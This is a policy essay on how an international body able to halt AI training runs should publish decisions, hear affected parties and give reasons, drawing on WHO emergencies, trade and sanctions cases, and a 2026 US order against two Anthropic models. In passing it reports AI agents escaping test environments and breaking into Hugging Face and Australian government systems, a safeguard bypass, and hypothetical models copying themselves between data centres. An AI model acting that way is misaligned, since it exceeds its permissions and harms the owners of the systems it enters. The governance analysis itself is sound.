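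That was a reasonable worry, but secrecy also hid existing connections. Journalists later found that many members had close ties to the pharmaceutical industry, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The WHO's new emergency powers* (2014), and the industry stood to gain because a declaration raised demand for its products. In early 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which consists of national legislators, opened an inquiry. Its rapporteur, Paul Flynn, complained that anyone studying the conflicts of interest had to rely entirely on investigative journalism, because the WHO would not release the members' names or declarations of interest.

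The inquiry could invite WHO officials to answer questions but could not compel them. The resulting resolution called for more transparency but, as Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal note, did not accuse the WHO of wrongdoing. So the inquiry did not show that drug companies had bought the decision, but the secrecy was still damaging because it prevented outsiders from ruling this out.

The WHO's own reviewers also asked for more openness, and the practice changed. In 2013 it published the names and short biographies of the members of its committee on MERS, another respiratory disease. In August 2014 it released the Ebola committee's recommendations along with its members' names. By 2016, Heath reports, it was naming all members and disclosing their conflicts of interest from the outset.

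Pressure on the members would be a bigger problem for a halt body. A targeted halt affects one company, which would have a strong reason to find out who was about to vote on it, and its government might too. However, full anonymity would probably fail. Few people understand the largest training runs, and many of those who do are likely to have worked for, advised or owned shares in a developer. A member with shares in a developer might want to spare it or to stop its rivals.

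A reasonable compromise would be for the body to publish the names and financial interests of all panel members when they take up their posts. In an urgent case, it could then keep secret only which members were sitting, and release their names when the order took effect. Lobbyists would still know who was on the panel, but they would find it harder to put pressure on the right members while the case was being decided.

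### Criteria that changed, and decisions not to act

Before the swine flu outbreak, the WHO had published a plan that divided a pandemic into six phases, with criteria for moving between them and advice for each. The plan was designed for a deadly bird flu. Swine flu turned out to be fairly mild for most people, but it spread widely enough to meet the criteria. Heath recounts that staff quietly removed references to severity from WHO documents, including a website passage that linked pandemics with "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO could instead have said that the plan did not fit. After these changes, officials had to explain why they were raising the alert to the highest phase for a "mild" pandemic.

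A halt body could face the same difficulty. Suppose its published criteria covered models that could carry out cyberattacks or help make weapons, and a model then began copying itself between data centres. The body might have to act although its criteria did not cover this. It would do better to admit openly that it was departing from them than to rewrite them afterwards. Publishing every version of the criteria with its date would make a quiet change easy to spot.

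The WHO's next failure was acting too slowly. In March 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was unprecedented in scale, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August. In the meantime it stressed that governments and its own regional office had primary responsibility. Leaked emails later showed that senior officials saw a declaration as a last resort and feared the affected countries would consider it a "hostile act".

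When the WHO later made the declaration, it cited an infected passenger who had flown from Liberia to Lagos in July. Heath calls this justification "paper thin", because the virus had already spread across three countries and the Regulations require only a risk of international spread. The real argument against a declaration was partly diplomatic, and the public could not challenge it without having heard it.

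If the duty to publish applied only to halts, a halt body could hide the same sort of reasoning by doing nothing. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal observe that the idea of holding an international organisation legally responsible for failing to use its emergency powers is far less developed than responsibility for misusing them. A halt body could at least disclose each time its members formally considered a halt and decided against it. It would have to wait before naming the developer, since the news might harm an innocent company or warn one still under investigation.

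### What the 2024 amendments altered

States amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes entered into force in September 2025, according to WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. The new wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), adds a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must already meet the test for an ordinary emergency. It must also have spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so, and it must require rapid and better-coordinated international action. Whenever the Director-General declares an emergency, he or she must now decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency.

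The WHO used the distinction in May 2026, when it declared an emergency over an outbreak of the Bundibugyo type of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. According to The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of 'worse' pandemic* (2026), the WHO called the outbreak extraordinary because no approved vaccine or treatment existed for that virus, and warned of a high risk to neighbouring countries. It also said the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, so readers could see which threshold the WHO thought the outbreak had crossed.

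The experts who reviewed the 2014 Ebola response asked for an intermediate alert level, below a full emergency, that would warn the world sooner. A halt body might find such a level useful for dangers common to many systems, since hospitals and other users could prepare for a possible stoppage. If the alert concerned only one developer's model, it would mainly give that developer a reason to hurry before a halt.

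Under the amendments, if a state refuses the WHO's help in assessing a possible emergency, the WHO "should" also share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough. The earlier wording was "may". In the resolution that adopted the changes, printed with the World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, states asked the Director-General to develop the risk assessment method behind declarations and review it regularly with them. This is a better way to change criteria than editing a website during an outbreak, although governments could be consulted without the public seeing the result.

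Article 11 retains an older rule. When a state reports a possible emergency, the WHO generally may not share the information with other states until certain conditions are met, such as the Director-General declaring an emergency. The rule encourages early reports, because a government can ask for help without immediately alarming its trading partners.

### Why expertise is not enough

Publishing more facts would not have solved all of the WHO's problems. Heath, a lawyer then at the US State Department, argues that expert bodies in emergencies tend to reach decisions that neither science nor politics can justify. These bodies ask for deference because they know more than others. But declaring an emergency means judging that the situation justifies extraordinary power, and no measurement can settle that. Someone has to weigh a possible disaster against economic harm that is certain, often with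 poor information.

This weighing needs a political process, even a very short one. Once that process takes in caution, diplomacy and the interests of powerful states, the body can no longer defend the result as purely scientific. Yet a body that has relied on its expertise usually lacks the representation and public participation that would justify a political choice. Critics can then accuse it of doing too much, as they did the WHO over swine flu, or too little, as they did over Ebola. In both cases the WHO struggled to explain its decision on whether to declare an emergency.

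A halt would raise the same difficulty. Suppose evaluators report that a model broke into a test network in three attempts out of ten. The figure is evidence about the model, but deciding whether the danger justifies shutting down a data centre that thousands of businesses use also takes a value judgement. A body that published the figure alone would make its decision look more scientific than it was. It could instead publish two statements, one on what it believes about the model and how confident it is, and another on why it thinks the risk justifies the disruption.

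The argument applies less to some designs than to others, because a council of states would have a better political claim than the WHO's secretariat. With the Executive Council in the If Anyone Builds It draft, for instance, the danger might be that governments overrule the evaluators and then present the outcome as expert advice. Publishing the evaluators' conclusion separately would make this harder.

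Some legal scholars doubt that law can control emergency decisions at all. Adrian Vermeule argues that officials under pressure will stretch vague standards such as proportionality to fit whatever they want to do. Heath takes the point seriously but finds it much less persuasive against procedural rules, which specify who decides and whom they must consult. The same reasoning favours precise duties of disclosure. If a treaty requires the body to publish an order within 24 hours, everyone can see whether it did, whereas a duty to be "as open as circumstances allow" would be very easy to stretch.

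### Three remedies applied to a halt

One of Heath's three principles for designing emergency bodies is "managed decentralization", which would leave an outbreak to national governments and expert networks for as long as they could cope. An international committee would meet early and provide a place to debate whether to step in, but it would recommend declaring an emergency only if national systems were overwhelmed. The MERS committee came close to this model, since it began work in 2013 and had met nine times by June 2015 without finding an emergency.

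The national regulator would get the first chance to stop a dangerous run. The halt body would step in only after finding that the regulator could not or would not act, and it would publish that finding. The public could check that finding more easily than a general statement that a model was dangerous.

But deference failed during the Ebola outbreak partly because many observers thought that local governments had captured the WHO's regional offices. A regulator whose government wants its own companies to win an AI race may be no more independent. An early committee meeting could also reveal that a halt was being considered, and a developer who learned of it might speed up. The halt body could avoid this by meeting on fixed dates whether or not anything was wrong.

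"Epistemic openness" means that the people who decide should know, as far as possible, all the main consequences of their decision. Heath suggests defining relevant expertise more broadly, making appointments provisional to allow time for public comment, and regularly reconsidering who sits on the committee. The WHO took a small step in this direction in 2014 by appointing a bioethicist to advise the Ebola committee. A halt panel would need people who understand hospitals, payment systems and power grids as well as people who can test models. The public would have to comment before an emergency, while the body was filling its standing panel.

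Adding more kinds of expertise to a panel can also muddle its advice. If the specialists cannot explain the technical material to the other members, the people with the best access to it will dominate. In AI, those people might be the developers' staff or their recent colleagues. A broad panel would therefore need technical advisers with no stake in the outcome.

"Forced dissent" is probably the easiest of the three to adopt. Before each meeting, every expert would briefly write down what they would do and why. They might also have to say what evidence would change their minds. Heath thinks this is practical because the WHO already sends members its questions in advance, so they would only have to reply. Members of a halt panel could each write a page in an hour or so, before the chair circulated a draft order. If the halt continued, the public could later compare new test results with the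 evidence members had said would change their minds.

Heath is more cautious about opening the committee's deliberations to the public. Openness might encourage debate, but it might also move the real discussion to private calls and make the public meeting a staged one. Written statements avoid some of this because members can write them frankly and the body can publish them later. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm, because emergencies, as Heath points out, usually last long enough for people to revise their decisions, and a halt that began overnight might also continue for months.

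The body could publish the vote totals with the order, since a national regulator that has to carry it out should know whether it passed by one vote. It could also publish how each state representative voted at the same time, because they act for their governments. Independent experts might need protection from retaliation, so the body could wait a few weeks before publishing how each of them voted.

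### Which secrets expire

The timetable below is one way to combine these points. Its last column lists secrets that a halt body might reasonably claim, some of which would need to be kept much longer than others.

| What to publish | When | What could stay secret, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger criteria | Before any halt, with every later version | Test tasks, while evaluators still use them |
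| Members and their interests | Before any halt, when members take up their posts | Who is sitting on an urgent case, until the order takes effect |
| The order | With the halt, once the hardware has stopped | Exact positions and security of the chips, while they remain at risk |
| Votes | Totals and states' votes with the halt | Individual experts' votes, for a few weeks |
| Dissents | A few weeks after the halt | Passages that would reveal protected evidence |
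| Evidence | A summary with the halt, the rest in stages afterwards | Dangerous methods and intelligence sources, while disclosure would cause harm |

The risk of warning a developer about a halt justifies complete secrecy, but only briefly. At full speed, 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the If Anyone Builds It draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours. A developer with that many chips who heard about the halt a day early could start and finish such a run. A connection of ten gigabits per second could copy a finished two-terabyte model elsewhere in under half an hour.

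Once a developer's hardware has stopped, publishing the halt order can no longer help that developer rush its run. The body might still have to delay publication if it was about to halt other developers with similar systems, because the first order would alert them. The treaty could allow a delay until the last of a linked group of orders had taken effect, up to a limit of perhaps two days. Without a limit, the body could keep an order secret indefinitely by saying that more were coming.

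Test results can stay dangerous after a halt, because a full account of how a model broke into a bank or designed a pathogen might teach readers to do the same. The comparison with the WHO is weak here, since details of symptoms and transmission generally help doctors control a disease. The halt body could publish the type of capability, how often it appeared and who ran the tests, but withhold the methods and the model's outputs. Some of the withheld material would become safe to publish over time, for example after software companies had repaired the flaws that the model exploited.

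The body would also have reason to keep harmless test tasks secret, because a developer who obtained them could train its next model to pass. The body could publish what the tests measure and what counts as a failure without revealing the tasks.

State intelligence may need the longest protection, especially if it came from an informant inside a laboratory. Article 11 of the Health Regulations would be a good model for reports that governments make about training runs in their own countries, because the need for confidentiality mostly ends once the body has acted. But a halt might put informants in greater danger, so Article 11 would be a poor model for protecting them. The body could still disclose that it had relied on intelligence from a member state, and whether independent evidence supported it. Without that disclosure, a government could use secret accusations to shut down its rivals'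 projects.

The case for keeping chip locations secret is stronger for smaller sites than for the largest data centres. A complete list of monitored sites would help thieves and saboteurs, and idle chips would still be worth stealing during a halt. But the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to conceal, so the body would gain little by refusing to name the operator and region of one it had closed. It could reasonably keep floor plans, serial numbers and the addresses of smaller sites secret.

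Officials can describe almost anything embarrassing as sensitive, so the body would need to account for what it keeps secret. It could publish a list of what it had withheld, giving for each item the type of secret and a date on which it would release the material unless it could give a new reason not to. An independent reviewer would need access to the withheld material itself.

### What a signature can prove

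Buterin's plan for weekly signatures includes a way to enforce publication automatically. The hardware could refuse any signature that the three bodies had not posted on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.

A posted signature would be good evidence that each body had decided to let the hardware run, unless someone had stolen a key. But the public could not learn the reasons from it, because members who had spent two days studying test results would produce the same kind of signature as members who had signed without reading them or had taken bribes. The public would learn even less from a missing signature, which might be due only to a technical failure.

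The publication schedule could also give developers advance warning of a halt. Operators would need time to install each signature, so the bodies might post it on Sunday for the week beginning Monday. If no signature appeared on Sunday morning, every developer would know that a halt was likely the next day and would have enough time for the 17-hour run described above. Posting later would shorten the warning but make accidental stoppages more likely.

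The bodies could make their decisions easier to check by publishing a hash with each signature or formal refusal. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. Before acting, each body would record its vote, the members' statements and the evidence, then publish the hashes and keep the files secret. When it released a file months later, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had rewritten the reasons since the decision, as WHO staff had rewritten their description of a pandemic.

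The body would need a separate hash for each document, so that it could release the members' statements while protecting an informant. It would also have to add random text to very short files. If a file contained only "yes" or "no", an outsider could calculate the hash of each answer and see which one matched. Even then, a hash could not show that the reasons were honest, only that the body had written them down by the time it published the hash.

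## Participation: which states, firms and users must be heard

An order to shut down one data centre could affect a dozen governments and several million people, and the halt body may never have dealt with most of them. Some should take part because they know facts the body needs, but if it invited only the best-informed, it would mostly hear from AI companies. Others should take part because they have so much to lose that deciding without them would be unfair, even if they could add little to the evidence.

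### Who a halt would affect

| Affected party | What it could tell the halt body | Who could speak for it |
|---|---|---|
| State that hosts the data centre | What a sudden stop would do to the power grid and local services | Its compute regulator, with the grid operator |
| State that rents compute abroad | Which of its public services run on the hardware | A contact office in its government |
| Chip owner | Who rents the chips, and whether it can stop one customer without the rest | The company |
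| Developer | What the run is for, how far it has got, where copies of the model are | The company |
| Users such as hospitals | How long they can manage without the service | An association or an appointed advocate |
| People whom the AI system endangers | What harm it has already done | Their government, or an appointed advocate |

The host state is easy to find. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so the grid operator might ask the body ordering the halt to turn the machines off in stages over an hour or two. The body should usually agree, unless the delay would let a dangerous run finish.

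States that rent compute abroad are much easier to overlook. A small country's weather service might run its flood forecasts on chips in another country. The halt body's register would show who owned the site, but perhaps not that the weather service used it. The service could have bought its computing time through a reseller and might not know which building it was using. The treaty could require operators to keep a list of customers that provide essential services, and to contact those customers as soon as a halt order arrived. Operators would then not need to give their customer lists to an international agency in advance.

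Chip owners and developers are often different companies with different interests. If a developer has broken the training limits, the firm that rented it the chips may have done nothing wrong and will want to keep its other customers online. That firm can say whether its network allows them to stay online while the developer's chips are halted. The developer knows when it last saved its work. If it saved an hour ago, it would lose little more than a day to a one-day halt, but if it last saved a week ago, it could also lose that week's work. Either company might lie, so the body would do best to ask questions whose answers an inspector can check.

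The last group in the table would often want the halt to continue. In a hearing limited to the companies the order restricts, only the body itself would argue for keeping it. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, gave the UN Security Council an example in September 2026. He said AI agents belonging to OpenAI had escaped their testing environment and broken into his company's systems, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A general halt at that moment might have switched off the defence while leaving any attacker running on hardware the order didn't cover. The victim would probably mention this risk straight away, but a panel of model testers could easily miss it.

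States can be victims too. On the same day, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and read files that were not public. A state in that position has an interest in a halt even if it neither hosts nor rents the hardware.

### Speaking for people who cannot all be heard

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about who must be heard in two Denver tax cases. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), it held that the city owed landowners a hearing before fixing what each had to pay for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it held that property owners were not owed a hearing before the state raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained that the earlier case involved a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.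 When a rule covered a whole city, he thought, it was impractical to give everyone a direct voice, and citizens were protected instead by their power over those who made the rule.

Many halts would affect a few companies on individual grounds and a large number of users on much the same ground. Holmes's distinction would therefore give the companies a hearing but not the users. He left out the larger group because its members had political power over the officials who made the rule. That reason does not apply to an international body, because hospital patients in Peru cannot vote its officials out, so users would need someone to speak for them.

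The obvious choice to represent firms and users is their own government, but it may want to protect a national AI company or damage a foreign one. It may also lack a suitable official to send. An opinion article in IPS Journal argues that the Basel Committee works because its members have roughly the same mandates at home. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and the article says those ministries cannot investigate or sanction companies. At an AI agency, an expert regulator from one country might therefore sit opposite a diplomat from another who has no technical staff to consult.

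Associations of hospitals or banks know their members' needs, but large members tend to run them, poorer countries may have none, and few could answer a call at two in the morning. A permanent advocate could fill some of those gaps. The halt body would pay this official to argue for users and endangered people whom nobody else represented, and the advocate's staff would learn before any emergency how long a typical hospital can work without AI. But the advocate would depend on the body for money and might never have met the people concerned. It would probably be best to use associations in ordinary consultations and the advocate in emergencies, and to require the advocate to report to the associations afterwards.

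### The shrimp dispute

In the *Shrimp–Turtle* litigation, foreign states won a right to be heard, but this did little to change the final outcome. Sea turtles drown when they are caught in shrimp trawlers' nets. The United States required its own boats to fit a turtle excluder device, a grid that guides turtles out through an opening. A 1989 law also banned shrimp imports from countries where fishing threatened the turtles, unless American officials certified that those countries protected them about as well as the United States did.

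The government first applied the ban to countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adapt. An American court then ordered it to apply the ban worldwide from May 1996, which left other countries about four months. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

In its October 1998 report, *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, the Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a restriction on trade, but objected to how the United States had applied the ban. Applicant countries had no formal chance to be heard, received no written decision with reasons and could not appeal. A country that failed found out because its name was missing from a published list. US officials had also in effect required other countries to adopt the American programme, whatever their local conditions. They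 even turned away shrimp caught with the approved device if the boats came from an uncertified country.

The United States kept the law but rewrote its guidelines in 1999. Officials began giving each applicant a preliminary assessment and a chance to respond before the final decision. They also accepted other methods that protected turtles about as well, and allowed shipments from individual boats that used the device. Malaysia objected that the United States should have concluded an international agreement before restricting trade. In October 2001 the Appellate Body decided that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate were enough, and the ban stayed. Malaysia's appeal was mainly about negotiation and flexibility, so the second ruling is only weak evidence that the new hearings were good enough.

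A good purpose did not excuse the United States from hearing the exporters, and the danger of advanced AI would not by itself excuse a halt body. The missing name on the list resembles a missing signature in Buterin's scheme, where an operator would learn of a halt when its hardware stopped. The ruling on alternative methods could help an operator whose verification equipment differs from the agency's but works equally well. The shipments from individual boats suggest how a careful developer might keep working in a country whose government had broken the treaty.

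The comparison fails on speed. Turtle protection was a long-running problem, so officials lost little by waiting a few weeks for an exporter's reply, whereas a halt body might have only a few hours. Legal correction took even longer, almost five and a half years from the worldwide ban to the second ruling, and a developer might not survive such a wait.

The right to be heard also belonged to governments. The trade agreements protected exporting states, and neither ruling gave a fisherman or a shrimp company a right to a hearing in Washington. A developer could not rely on *Shrimp–Turtle* if its own government stayed silent. The 1998 ruling did allow WTO panels to accept unsolicited written briefs from outsiders, in that case environmental groups, but it did not require them to. A similar rule for users affected by a halt would take little time or effort, but it would not guarantee that anyone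 read what they sent.

### Consulting before there is an emergency

Much of the argument about a halt could take place years before one. The halt body could publish draft thresholds, trigger criteria and exemptions, accept comments for perhaps three months, and answer the main objections when it adopted the final version. *Global Governance as Administration* (Kingsbury, Krisch and colleagues, 2005), the foreword to a journal symposium, notes that the Basel Committee and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had already adopted notice-and-comment procedures. Neither is a national agency, so the method can work across borders. The foreword also mentions the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty with rules on how foreigners take part in another country's administrative procedures. National compute regulators could open their own consultations to foreign users in the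 same way.

For example, a draft criterion might allow a halt if a model breaks out of its test environment, without being told to, in more than one attempt out of ten. Developers could argue about the figure, security researchers about the test, and hospitals about what should stay on after a halt. If the alarm came two years later, the remaining questions would be whether the model broke out that often, whether the evaluators set up the test properly, and whether the same model is now running in the data centre. A developer could give useful answers in an hour, but an hour would be too short to debate whether one in ten was the right figure.

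Early consultation has a drawback for companies, because the body would not let them dispute the criterion once an emergency had begun. That seems fair to a developer that had the chance to comment, but less fair to one founded a year later, which should be able to challenge the criterion at a later hearing. The body could also reopen its criteria for comment every year, since the technology changes quickly.

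The people with most to lose may not comment. A hospital manager is unlikely to read a consultation on floating-point operations, or to realise that it could affect the software that analyses the hospital's scans. The body would have to ask specific questions, such as which services could not stop for 24 hours, and send them to health ministries and hospital associations in languages their staff read.

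The plan is weakest against a danger that nobody foresaw. Before the Security Council meeting, a European diplomat asked whether interacting algorithms might one day start a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*. Trading systems from four companies might also react to one another and disrupt payments in several countries, although each had passed every test. If the body could act only under its published criteria, and those criteria all concerned single models, it could not intervene.

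A treaty would therefore probably need a residual clause for comparable dangers. But if the body used it against the four companies, the dispute would go beyond the facts, because nobody would have had a chance to discuss whether such interactions justify a halt, what would prove them, or whether stopping one company would be enough. The body would still know from the earlier work which services to spare, whom to call, and how to stop part of a site, but it could not claim to have already heard the companies on the new questions. It should say openly that it is using the residual clause, give the companies a fuller later hearing than usual, and start a public consultation on a new criterion within days. If it kept using the clause without taking these steps, the original consultation would soon mean very little.

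### Whose interests the body would overlook

Even in a consultation open to everyone, some groups would be heard more than others. Stewart (2014), in *Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, argues that global regulators systematically pay more attention to powerful states and well-organised businesses than to weaker groups and vulnerable individuals. He calls this neglect "disregard" when it is unjustified, since no regulator can satisfy every interest. He attributes it to deep structural causes in specialised, mission-focused bodies. Because of disregard, regimes that would protect weaker groups are also often ineffective or absent.

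A halt body would be highly specialised. Its mission would incline it to stop dangerous systems, while the AI companies would press it to leave them on. Everyone involved could overlook a small country's weather service without intending it harm.

In November 2001, the United States and the UN put Al-Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer and telecommunications company, on their terrorist sanctions lists. Stewart records that tens of thousands of Somalis could no longer reach the money their relatives abroad were sending. Al-Barakaat was the country's largest employer, and small businesses had to close. One of the BBC reports he cites is headlined "US Shuts Down Somalia Internet". Sweden asked the United States to remove two Swedish citizens who were also listed, and in 2002 the United States and the Security Council agreed. The Somalis who depended on the company were not on the list, and their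 country barely had a working government to speak for them. A halt order against a single data centre could leave its users in much the same position.

Stewart points out that a regulator can disregard people in its procedure without harming their interests in the result. A halt body might never consult hospitals and still, by luck, choose an order that spared them. It could also hold a hearing and ignore what it heard, so participation alone gives users limited protection. Compensation could add to that protection. After the UN refused to compensate victims of a cholera epidemic in Haiti, Stewart argued that a standing compensation system would give it a reason to take more care. If a halt body had to pay for some of the harm to essential services, its budget staff would ask about hospitals even if no hospital had commented.

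The Indian international lawyer B. S. Chimni makes a more radical criticism in *Co-option and Resistance* (2005). He argues that international institutions increasingly serve a transnational class of business owners, and that better procedure can lend legitimacy to rules that remain unjust. On this view, a poor country that takes part in a consultation may only help powerful states claim that everyone was heard. *Shrimp–Turtle* gives this view some support, since four Asian countries won the procedural argument but the United States still ended up with a lawful ban.

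Written comments can also favour the rich. Many developing countries objected when the WTO began to accept outside briefs, partly because well-funded Western groups could write more of them. At the Codex Alimentarius Commission, poorer countries can attend food-safety meetings but often struggle to pay for experts, while richer countries' delegations have included food companies' staff. In a consultation on compute thresholds, a large developer could submit 200 pages of technical analysis, while a health ministry might be able to send only a letter.

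Kingsbury and colleagues, who supported global administrative law, raised two open questions about it in the 2005 foreword. They asked whether its tools were mostly Western concepts imposed on less powerful countries, and whether procedure would help social movements or favour companies that can afford complicated proceedings all over the world.

Still, there are good replies to Chimni. Powerful companies can usually reach officials privately, so abolishing formal hearings would mainly silence those who cannot. The shrimp exporters also gained more than a hearing, because the United States began to accept other methods and individual shipments. Chimni himself accepts, as his title suggests, that procedure can be a limited means of resistance. His criticism is hardest to answer where the underlying power is divided unequally. If a treaty let two or three chip-producing states set every threshold,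 other countries could comment for years without changing much. They would need voting seats on the council, as well as money for technical advice.

### Who spoke at the Security Council

France chaired a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists four invited speakers: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, and the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Delangue.

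IPS Journal complained that Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry and that, apart from government representatives, no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society had spoken. The complaint is fair about the invited speakers, but the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, addressed the session as a government representative. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) quotes her as saying that developing countries must not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or just receive standards they had little part in shaping. A country that rented its compute from abroad could make the same objection to a halt it had little part in deciding.

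The Council had chosen differently a year earlier, in September 2025. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* lists the opening speakers as Secretary-General António Guterres, Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi. None of them ran a company, and one of them, Choi, is a woman.

Among the company heads, Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Delangue warned of an "asymmetry of power" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He concluded that open-source models, which are also his company's business, are important. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." This is a good reason to invite developers.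 But the Council would also need to know what depends on the technology, and no hospital, bank or grid operator was among the invited speakers.

Some governments would keep users and firms out of the formal process. Xinhua reports that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and wanted international dialogue to remain between governments. If a halt treaty followed that approach, users and firms would again be heard only if their own state chose to speak for them.

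*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025), the transcript of a Security Council debate, shows the Council using two of its rules on who may speak. Under rule 37, it may invite a state that is not a Council member if it considers that state's interests specially affected. Under rule 39, it may invite other people it considers competent to supply information. Neither rule entitles a company or a hospital to speak because a decision would harm it. The meeting was only a briefing, so the Council did not owe anyone a hearing as a body about to issue a halt order would. But if a halt treaty copied these rules, a hospital could speak only if the halt body thought it had useful information.

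## Reasons: what a halt order must say

If a halt order cites only "a serious risk", the developer can probably do little except deny that the risk exists. But if the order includes the finding that the model broke out of a test network in six of 20 attempts, the developer's engineers can check the logs and may find that someone set up the network wrongly.

Having to write reasons can also change the decision, because an official who must name the criterion that a model has met may realise that it hasn't met any. Later, a reviewer can hold the body to its written grounds, so the body can't wait to see which justification holds up best and then claim to have relied on it from the start.

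In June 2026 the United States government cut off two AI models in one evening and gave almost no written reasons. The dispute that followed shows fairly clearly what those reasons left out.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

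Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, reportedly warned the White House that users might be able to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico's reporting.

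At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a government licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. It had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

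Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. In it, Lutnick referred to the risk of foreign "military-intelligence" use and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" but, as Gizmodo points out, did not mention cybersecurity or the conversation with Jassy.

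The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can use one to tell a particular company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that such letters take effect immediately, without notice and comment. The bureau had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

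Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter applied to all foreign nationals, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought public reports of the models' offensive capabilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but that nobody had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

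### Two accounts of the same demonstration

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's account, which Rozenshtein reports. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and he called the export control a reluctant last resort.

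Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company did not say in its statement whether officials had first asked it to fix or withdraw the model. If they had, the Harvard Law Review essay's description of a letter "issued without warning" is only partly fair. But an executive who gets several urgent calls from officials still may not know which findings the government will rely on.

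The two sides may have disagreed less about what happened than about why it mattered. In the calls that Fortune (2026) describes, Anthropic argued that other available models could easily do the same thing, and officials answered that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. If the government's rule was that a powerful model's safeguards must not fail, Anthropic's comparison with other models was irrelevant. If the rule was that a model must not give attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, the comparison might have settled the case. Lutnick's letter contained neither rule, so Anthropic had to guess which one its arguments needed to address.

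The public evidence on severity mostly favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, more than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that other models were also good at finding security flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in the original report. It also said researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

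Commerce eased the controls before it explained them. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and his new letter came closer to giving reasons. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he did not identify the risks. On 30 June, about 18 days after the order, the department lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

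Lutnick's public statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" but gave no grounds for the original order. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department "never explained" the controls.

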